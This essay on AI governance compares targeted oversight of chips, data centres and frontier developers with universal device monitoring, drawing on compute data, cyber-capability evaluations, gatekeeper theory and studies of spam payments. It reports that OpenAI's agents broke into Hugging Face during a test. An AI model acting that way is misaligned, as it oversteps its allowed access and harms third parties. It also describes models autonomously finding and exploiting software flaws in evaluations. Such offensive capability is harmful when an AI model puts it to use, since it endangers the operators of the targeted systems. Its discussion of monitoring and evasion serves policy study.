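# Targeted oversight of AI: watching the high-risk stages of the supply chain instead of every AI system

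## The AI supply chain and two ways to oversee it

Targeted oversight of AI is a government policy of monitoring only the few companies and stages of AI production from which severe harm is most likely to come. The main alternative is universal device monitoring, in which the government would watch every device or program that runs AI, regardless of who owns it or how they use it. Supporters of either policy want early warning of harms too large to repair afterwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists several possible harms of this kind, including biological weapons, large influence operations and AI systems that deliberately cause harm because their goals differ from their makers' goals.

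The choice between the two policies depends a good deal on how the AI supply chain is structured. The chain runs from the machines that make chips, through data centres and the companies that train models, to the applications and devices that people use. One company supplies a chipmaking machine that the whole industry needs, while billions of people use the finished products, most of them for low-risk tasks such as translating a menu.

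### Basic terms

Compute is computing power. Engineers measure a chip's speed by the number of operations it can do per second, and the size of a training job by the total number of operations it takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. That is about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

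Training builds a model by processing a vast amount of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference uses most of the world's AI compute because people ask for so many answers.

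A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far from the frontier. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware.

### From chipmaking machines to users

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the path from chip to harm among seven kinds of actor and note that one company can play several parts. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells applications. The seven categories therefore describe roles, and the same few companies appear in several of them.

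**Chipmaking equipment.** Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and for the most advanced chips they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists it first in a market worth $136.2 billion that year, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not appear quickly. Outsiders can follow this stage through company revenues and analysts' rankings, but these give only totals, not each machine's destination.

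**Fabrication.** Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. Focus Taiwan, citing figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported that Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract-foundry market in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung came second, with less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue, according to TrendForce's ranking on DRAMeXchange. Those figures cover all kinds of chips, and Curl and Rozenshtein put TSMC's share of advanced chips at about 90%. TSMC does have competitors at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both released products made with their newest "2-nanometre" processes in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). So three companies can make chips of that generation, but TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. Outside analysts publish these companies' quarterly sales and even how full their production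 lines are.

**Chip design.** Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's market share at 80–95%. The upper end of that range is too high for all the chips in use, because Google's in-house chips alone supply roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Each chip's speed is published, so anyone who knows how many chips a company has can estimate its computing power.

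**Data centres and cloud rental.** Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents: it divides each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The conversion is rough because different chips suit different jobs.

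The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that looked only at who owns the chips would miss two of the most important companies in the field.

Data centers are the easiest part of the chain to see from outside. The largest use as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records some that went from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch's researchers start with news reports and satellite images, look for building permits and company statements, and then estimate each site's power, compute and cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check, because companies' own publications are not enough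 by themselves.

A photograph of a data centre's roof does not show what the chips inside are computing, but the operator knows somewhat more. It can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. Heim and colleagues explain that traffic helps distinguish the two main kinds of work, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model typically reads data stored on site.

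**Training, testing and internal deployment.** Tens of organisations worked at or near the frontier when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. The number with very large amounts of compute is smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five top developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
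|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. But final training runs use only part of a developer's compute. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers, and Epoch had earlier found that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments.

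The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch does not fully break down the rest, but likely users include social networks choosing which posts and advertisements to show, smaller language-model companies, and people running open-weight models. A large AI data centre is therefore not necessarily being used to build a frontier model.

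Outsiders see very little of what happens inside the developers. The wide intervals in the table reflect this. Of the five companies, only OpenAI has published its computing capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in units of electrical power. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to notify the US government of their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before Biden's order, officials typically learned of a new frontier model from its public announcement. By then, the company may already have tested the model and put it to work internally. This internal deployment leaves no product for outsiders to examine. Sastry and colleagues argue that it may even be more dangerous than external deployment if security is poor, because a model inside the company could more easily reach private code and data, including its own weights.

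**Release.** A developer can release a model by selling access or publishing the weights. With paid access, customers send requests over the internet, and the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The provider knows which accounts are using the model and can close them. With open weights, nobody has a complete list of users. Running one copy takes relatively little compute, so the computers running copies are extremely hard to find. Theft has the same result, and can put a model its developer never meant to release on the hardware of criminals or a hostile state.

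**Applications, devices and users.** This stage has too many actors to count. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes companies that build a system in-house, companies that pay for access to another firm's model and build on it, and companies that order a system made or adapted for them. One model can support many different products. Curl and Rozenshtein's examples include HireVue, which screens job applicants, and Cursor, which helps programmers write code. OpenAI's own products have around a billion users.

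At this end of the supply chain, an outsider can see the effects of a system where it is used. A hospital regulator, for example, can check how often a diagnostic tool is wrong. It is much harder to see which model a laptop is running, or what its owner has asked, without some access to the laptop. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected many phones to carry inference chips but did not expect those chips to be suitable for running the most powerful models.

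### Three policies, and watching versus forbidding

Targeted oversight would concentrate on the upper and middle parts of this chain, which are the chips, the large data centres and the frontier developers. Universal device monitoring would extend to the bottom of the chain. It would have to cover phones, office computers and hobbyists' machines, including those that have only ever run simple software, because no one can know beforehand which device has a dangerous program.

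People easily confuse a third policy, use-based rules, with these two because newspapers call all of them AI regulation. Use-based rules govern what an organisation does with AI in a particular activity, such as hiring or lending. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, was written to make developers of high-risk systems take reasonable care against discrimination. Such a rule can apply to a very simple program that decides who gets a loan, but it does not cover a powerful model that a developer is testing privately and has not yet put to any regulated use. A country can have use-based rules alongside either kind of monitoring.

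Monitoring means collecting information, such as who bought the chips, how large a data centre is and what the safety tests found, while restriction means forbidding something or requiring a licence for it. US export controls on AI chips are a restriction because they keep certain chips from certain buyers. A duty to report a large computing cluster is monitoring. Know-your-customer checks, which require a cloud company to establish who is renting its chips, are also monitoring, but they become a restriction when the law requires the company to refuse a customer.

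Heim and colleagues distinguish tracking compute from limiting access to it. The distinction matters because a person might accept a register of large data centres and still object to a government deciding who may train a model. Strictly speaking, targeted oversight is only monitoring. A government may well want powers to act on what it learns, but it has to justify those powers separately.

### The argument for targeted oversight

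The conclusion of the argument is that a government seeking early warning of severe harm from AI should watch a few stages of the supply chain and leave ordinary devices alone. It rests on four premises:

1. The harms that justify monitoring in advance come mainly from a few very capable systems.
2. Those systems must pass through a few stages that a government can see.
3. Watching those stages costs far less in privacy, money and error than watching every device.
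4. Other means can deal, in time, with whatever escapes.

The words "in advance" limit the first premise a great deal. Most law acts after someone has caused harm, when a court makes them pay damages or sends them to prison. Heim and colleagues think this is probably the right approach to many harms from AI. They would reserve action beforehand for cases such as catastrophes, where the damage is so large that no one could compensate for it. The premise can therefore be true even if small, cheap systems cause most of the everyday harm.

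The second premise is that a frontier developer must pass through stages of production that a government can see. Whatever its intentions, a developer needs advanced chips, somewhere to put them, and a period in which it trains and tests the model. The premise requires that the developer have no practical way around the watched stages. It doesn't require that the public be able to see them, because a government can use its legal powers to demand information that satellites can't detect, such as the results of internal tests.

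The third premise is a comparison, so it can be true even if targeted oversight is quite burdensome. Supporters can argue that targeted oversight protects privacy because it involves few people. Heim and colleagues argue that know-your-customer checks would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if they applied only to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud capacity. At the same error rate, screening more cases also produces more mistakes. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that screening billions of online marketplace transactions with even a low error rate would affect millions of harmless ones, and the same reasoning applies to screening devices.

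The fourth premise concerns what the watched stages miss, such as a small specialised model or a stolen copy of a large one. The "other means" it refers to include criminal law, the regulators of particular industries, and checks at the points where a plan made on a computer needs something from the physical world. For example, a person who has designed a pathogen with the help of AI still has to buy materials. The argument needs this premise because someone could accept the other three and still want every device watched, on the grounds that a single miss might be catastrophic.

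## Whether severe risk is concentrated in a few systems

The first premise of the argument is that the harms worth monitoring for in advance come mainly from a few very capable systems. Whether that is true depends partly on which harms are included. If they include harms from biased hiring programs, the premise is false, because any employer can buy such a program.

### Which harms justify monitoring in advance

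If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can reconsider the application, and a court can make it pay for the applicant's losses. But if someone used AI to shut down the computers of every hospital in a city, some patients would die, and no court could undo that. The attacker probably couldn't pay for the damage either.

In this argument, a high-risk system is one that could plausibly cause very large harm that nobody could reverse or compensate for, even if that harm is unlikely. The EU's AI Act instead applies "high-risk" to uses such as hiring and lending.

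Curl and Rozenshtein add that speed also matters, because a cyberattack on a power grid or a fake video in the last days of an election leaves officials little time to respond. But they also point out that lawmakers who act in advance have to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and may end up restricting a lot of harmless activity. Lawmakers who wait can learn from what goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed. Compensation can also be slow, expensive and uncertain, so a harm that a court could repair may go unrepaired. That is a reason to improve the courts and complaints systems, but only a weak reason to monitor everyone's software.

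According to the National Law Review, California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The words "single incident" in California's definition exclude severe harm that builds up over many incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein describe lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Those deaths are irreversible, and a product with a billion users could in time contribute to more than 50 of them without any one incident meeting the definition. One reason to still treat such cases separately is that a regulator can make the company change its product after the first deaths, whereas an engineered pandemic may do all its harm in the first incident.

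### Evidence from tests of hacking ability

The best evidence that severe risk is concentrated comes from cybersecurity, because testers can build a realistic target and let a model attack it. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported one such test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each of the leading models had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

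Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the ability to take over a network had been common among AI systems, many models would have finished the test or come close.

The target was easy in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

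Within weeks, a second developer had a model that could complete the attack. By May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, and it also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, that the earlier version had failed to complete. This is consistent with the premise that severe risk is concentrated in a few systems, but a government that wanted to know which systems those were would have to keep checking.

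OpenAI reported a further step in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model that the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level that calls for its strictest safeguards. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
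- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so its researchers built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During this test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

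These results partly address the worry that models succeed only against easy targets, though attacking a well-protected browser is different from attacking a company whose security team is watching its network. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and made the decision. It also compared Astra only with its own models, so we can't tell from the designation how many of its rivals' models would qualify.

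OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. This makes sense, since OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. If the danger starts before release, the few high-risk systems include some that the public has never used.

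All of this evidence is about hacking. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so the case that biological risk is concentrated in a few systems is much less direct.

### How many models are near the frontier

Another way to test the premise is to count the models trained with a very large amount of compute. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

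Epoch AI found 33 publicly known models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, in a list that runs to mid-2025. Twelve developers made them, and three of those developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) made 19. Only two models on the list exceed 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Developers often don't publish enough for a direct calculation, so Epoch's researchers infer many of the figures from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also found 22 other models that might be above 10^25.

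The number today is certainly higher. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models exceeded 10^26 but that other major developers would probably reach that level soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the lower threshold within months.

Two groups have tried to forecast the number of frontier AI models. Kumar and Manning (2025) projected it to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year. It doesn't count later versions of the same base model separately.

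| Source and date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for end of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Epoch AI, forecast for start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast for start of 2030 | not given | over 200 |

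The two forecasts for about now are similar, at 24 and 30 models above 10^26. Neither forecast suggests that such models will still be rare in 2030.

The number of models at the frontier grows much more slowly. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Epoch's main projection on a similar measure is 11 in 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. Brookings estimates that even fewer companies, about five to eight, fall under California's law, which reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. That count is rough, since Brookings also claims in the same explainer that no model had reached 10^26 operations, which seems to conflict with Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

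The premise that severe risk is concentrated in a few systems holds if "a few systems" means the systems near the frontier. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone builds a larger one. If Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network in 2026, it will still be able to in 2029, when a hundred other models may be able to do the same.

I think the best answer to this comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher.

 

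Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that new capabilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, and that a government that watches the frontier can see early what many more people will soon have. He expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. On this view, watching a few systems warns a government of each new dangerous capability while few people have access to it. It doesn't give the government lasting control once the capability has spread.

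### Small models that could be dangerous

A small model can be dangerous. Biological design tools are models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict what a molecule will do or to design a new one. A tool that helps design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. These tools can take far less compute to train than a chatbot, which has to learn languages, programming and much else.

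Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that President Biden's 2023 order applied to most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological data. Even that threshold might have been too high, since AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below it.

The order is no longer in force, and the training-compute thresholds that now apply are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 in 2025 and found none. A government that relied on these thresholds would therefore miss every biological design tool that Epoch could find.

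Lowering the compute threshold for all models wouldn't help much, because Epoch had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. A low threshold is practical only if it applies to a particular kind of data, so officials must know beforehand which fields are dangerous. They know about biology, but they could easily miss a small model in a field that nobody had thought to worry about.

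Supporters of targeted oversight can reply that an attacker needs more than a design tool. The tool's output is a sequence or a structure, and someone still has to judge whether the design is good and make it in a laboratory. A general-purpose model can guide a beginner through that work, so it could greatly increase the number of people who might try. This reply is reasonable for beginners, but it hardly applies to a trained biologist with a laboratory, who may gain more from the specialised tool than from any chatbot.

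Given this objection, the premise has to change. The systems worth watching are the most capable general-purpose models and specialised models in a few named fields, most clearly biology. That list is still short compared with all the devices that run AI, but a government can't draw it up by measuring compute alone.

### Everyday harms and rules on use

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms of AI into six groups: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. Only the security threats fit the definition of high-risk well. Ordinary systems cause much of the other harm. American judges have used a program called COMPAS for years to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, despite concerns about racial bias. By 2023, American police had run nearly a million searches with Clearview AI's facial recognition software. Neither product is a frontier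 model, so a government that watched only frontier developers would learn nothing about them.

Supporters of targeted oversight reply that use-based rules, backed by complaints and audits, can deal with these harms without monitoring every system.

For discrimination, this is the right kind of tool. Bias shows up in the pattern of decisions across many applicants, and the employer or lender has the records of those decisions. An inspector who could see every program on every office computer would still need them, and would also have to decide what counts as fair. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict.

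Similarly, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act lets the victim of an intimate deepfake notify a platform, which must then remove it. But federal courts blocked Hawaii's and California's laws against election deepfakes on the ground that they could restrict parody and satire, a problem that device monitoring would not have solved.

Fraud is harder to address, because a fraudster won't commission an audit, and by the time the victim complains the money may be gone. Ball counts fraud among the gravest harms his proposal for frontier developers is meant to address. But the victim of a single theft can at least be compensated, and banks and police already have ways to trace payments.

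It is unclear whether these laws work in practice. The EU AI Act has the most ambitious list of regulated uses, which includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Suppliers of systems for these uses will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the European Commission's proposal to postpone them, partly because the technical standards might not be ready. The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, until 2 August 2028.

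So the most ambitious example of the reply has no enforcement record, and won't have one for at least a year. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, became enforceable in August 2026, so someone who cares mainly about discrimination could fairly complain that the EU dealt with frontier AI first. Colorado's AI Act has also been delayed. Curl and Rozenshtein reported in March 2026 that it would not apply until at least that June.

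New York City's record of regulating automated hiring tools is poor. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain tools of this kind to get an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits and 13 had published notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools are covered.

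The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city had received only two complaints, which isn't surprising, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them.

This record weakens the claim that use-based rules already handle everyday harms. It doesn't support universal device monitoring, because New York's problem was that employers had no clear duty and officials didn't check compliance. A city could fix both by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses. Ball doesn't oppose use-based rules, but he warns that they can easily become onerous, and requiring a declaration for every tool in every industry might be.

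### The case against focusing on frontier models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the focus on frontier models for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to learn to use them. They expect the same of AI, however quickly the models improve. If they are right, a new capability at the frontier doesn't immediately lead to catastrophe, and society has time to adapt.

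They also argue that nobody can make a model safe by looking at the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a thief, because the difference lies in what the sender does with the email. The best defences are therefore downstream of the model, in email filters, software updates and the security of the networks that criminals attack. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it.

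The tests of hacking ability give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Mythos Preview took over a network that nobody was defending, and the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, which are the ordinary defences that *AI as Normal Technology* recommends. Astra's results are harder to reconcile with their view, because a model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected software can attack organisations that have installed every update.

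They object most strongly to restriction, such as attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they fear would concentrate power and leave society fragile. Monitoring is much easier to reconcile with their view. Defenders can repair their systems sooner if they learn what a model can do before attackers get it, and the developer's own tests are usually the first chance to find out.

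## What makes a stage a chokepoint, and how regulators choose one

A government can target the few AI systems that carry most of the severe risk only if it can find them. The second premise of the argument for targeted oversight therefore depends on how easily developers could bypass the stages that a government can see. Researchers who study fraud, spam and taxation worked on the same problem long before anyone considered it for AI.

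### Chokepoints, bottlenecks and thresholds

A chokepoint is a stage that the watched activity can hardly happen without and that a few identifiable actors control. Airport security is an example, because nearly every passenger has to go through it and it is clear who runs it.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that nobody can police. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and a company that can't hire them will struggle to build a frontier model. But a government can't station an inspector at that stage, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, move abroad or advise a friend informally.

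A threshold is a limit within a stage, such as the amount of liquid a passenger can carry through airport security or the 10^25 operations of training compute in the EU's AI Act. Officials can move a threshold that is in the wrong place, but no threshold will help if developers can avoid the whole stage.

### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. They compare it with data, with algorithms (the methods by which a model learns from data), with talent, and with the finished model, and rate each on four properties:

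| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly physical.

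Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips need so much electricity. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Data is easier to hide, since a stolen dataset fits on a few hard disks. Sastry and colleagues concede that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

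Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two customers can't use the same capacity at the same time. Algorithms are different because anyone who has read a published method can use it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. Talent is much harder to measure. The h-index, a common measure based on how often other scientists cite a researcher's papers, favours older researchers. Even with a better measure, a free country would have good reasons not to track where scientists go and whom they work with.

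The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Besides ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and Nvidia's designs, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is packaged with the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Fabrication seems to have become more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 source that put TSMC and Samsung's combined share of the contract-foundry market at 74.3%. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC alone had nearly that share.

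Even with this concentration, some steps may be avoidable. By 2023, Chinese manufacturers had made a fairly advanced "7-nanometre" chip for Huawei's phones, and some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently. A country that badly wanted its own chips might accept that inefficiency.

The four properties also don't establish that compute is worth watching. Governments have reason to count chips because more training compute has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as its developer uses more compute and data. The laws are poor at predicting when a model will learn a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. Compute records can therefore help officials work out who could build a frontier model, but someone still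 has to test what the model can do.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb typically needs uranium with about 90%. Enriching it that far takes an industrial plant. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, so inspectors concentrate on the material and the plants. The same reasoning supports watching chips over trying to keep algorithms secret.

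The analogy holds for finding large projects, but it is a much weaker guide to what a government could then do about them.

Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so finding it in an unexpected place is alarming. Finding an AI chip reveals less, because a chip that trains a dangerous model may be identical to one that recommends photographs to users. Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison for chips, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers precursor chemicals, some of which have large legitimate markets.

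The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so inspectors can use the same figure for decades. A figure for the compute needed to reach a given AI capability may be out of date within a year or two, because that amount falls as algorithms improve.

The most important difference is that someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training, and can give copies to a hundred other people. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium for each bomb it builds.

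### When a third party makes a good gatekeeper

Most of the companies in the upper part of the supply chain would not themselves use AI to hurt anyone. They supply people who might. Lawyers have a long-standing theory about when to give such suppliers duties. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but might have prevented, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He set out four conditions:

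1. The misconduct is serious, and realistic penalties don't deter the people who commit it.
2. The gatekeeper doesn't already have enough private reason to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to a group that is training a model to attack power grids. The case meets the first condition, because the group couldn't pay for the damage and may not care about prison. It probably meets the second, because the cloud company earns money from the group and wouldn't bear most of the harm.

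The third condition is harder to meet. If one cloud company refuses the group, the group can try another or buy its own chips, so a duty on one company is nearly useless. The law would have to cover almost every supplier of large clusters. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on what officials want to know. A cloud company can easily report that a customer has rented 50,000 chips for three months, but finding out what the customer is training is much harder and more intrusive.

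Kraakman's theory requires a gatekeeper that can stop misconduct, whereas targeted oversight only requires the cloud company to report the customer. A gatekeeper that can't prevent the misconduct may still give a useful warning. But the theory doesn't fit frontier developers, who build the dangerous system themselves. They have the strongest reason to play down the danger, so a government that relied on their reports would need some way to check them.

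Gatekeepers can also have too much power. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners who break the rules. This helps regulators who are short of money and staff, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed system gives private firms broad authority with no accountability. If a cloud company wrongly decided that a university laboratory was suspicious, the laboratory could lose access to its computing without seeing the evidence. A duty to report creates less of this danger than a duty to refuse service.

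### Spam and the difference between concentration and control

The best test of a chokepoint comes from junk email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the spam business from the email to the delivered package. They gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders on sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then identified the companies that registered the sites' domain names, hosted the sites and processed the payments.

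Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods in the study, weighted by the amount of spam that advertised them. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so they assumed that sites in the same sales programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single registrar, NauNet, having registered almost 40% of the domain names. But about 900 accredited registrars were in business, and a new name could cost less than a dollar. A seller who lost a bank needed days or weeks to find another, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged each stage by how many alternatives the spammers had and how much time and money it took to switch, rather than by market share alone.

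Companies that owned the affected brands later tried this out. They bought counterfeit goods under cover and complained to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes over two years and recorded what happened to the next purchase after a merchant account went out of use:

| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | With no complaint (185 accounts) |
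|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But most sellers found another bank, and purchases failed only slightly more often than without a complaint. The banks therefore look like a poor chokepoint.

The results for software sellers were much better. After complaints, 6 of 16 purchases failed, compared with 8 of 44 without complaints. The numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support the result. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in an underground forum wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because it covered every software programme and pursued each new account immediately. Even banks that specialised in risky customers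 had no reason to take on a seller who was certain to bring trouble.

Card networks require a code for the type of goods in each sale, and in 2010 close to 90% of the medicine sales had the right one. After Visa tightened its rules, the medicine sellers began to disguise their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70% of the codes were wrong. Some sellers also demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which drove away real customers too. A cloud customer could similarly disguise a training run as something harmless. Officials who watch a chokepoint should expect the information they get to become less reliable once people know they are watching.

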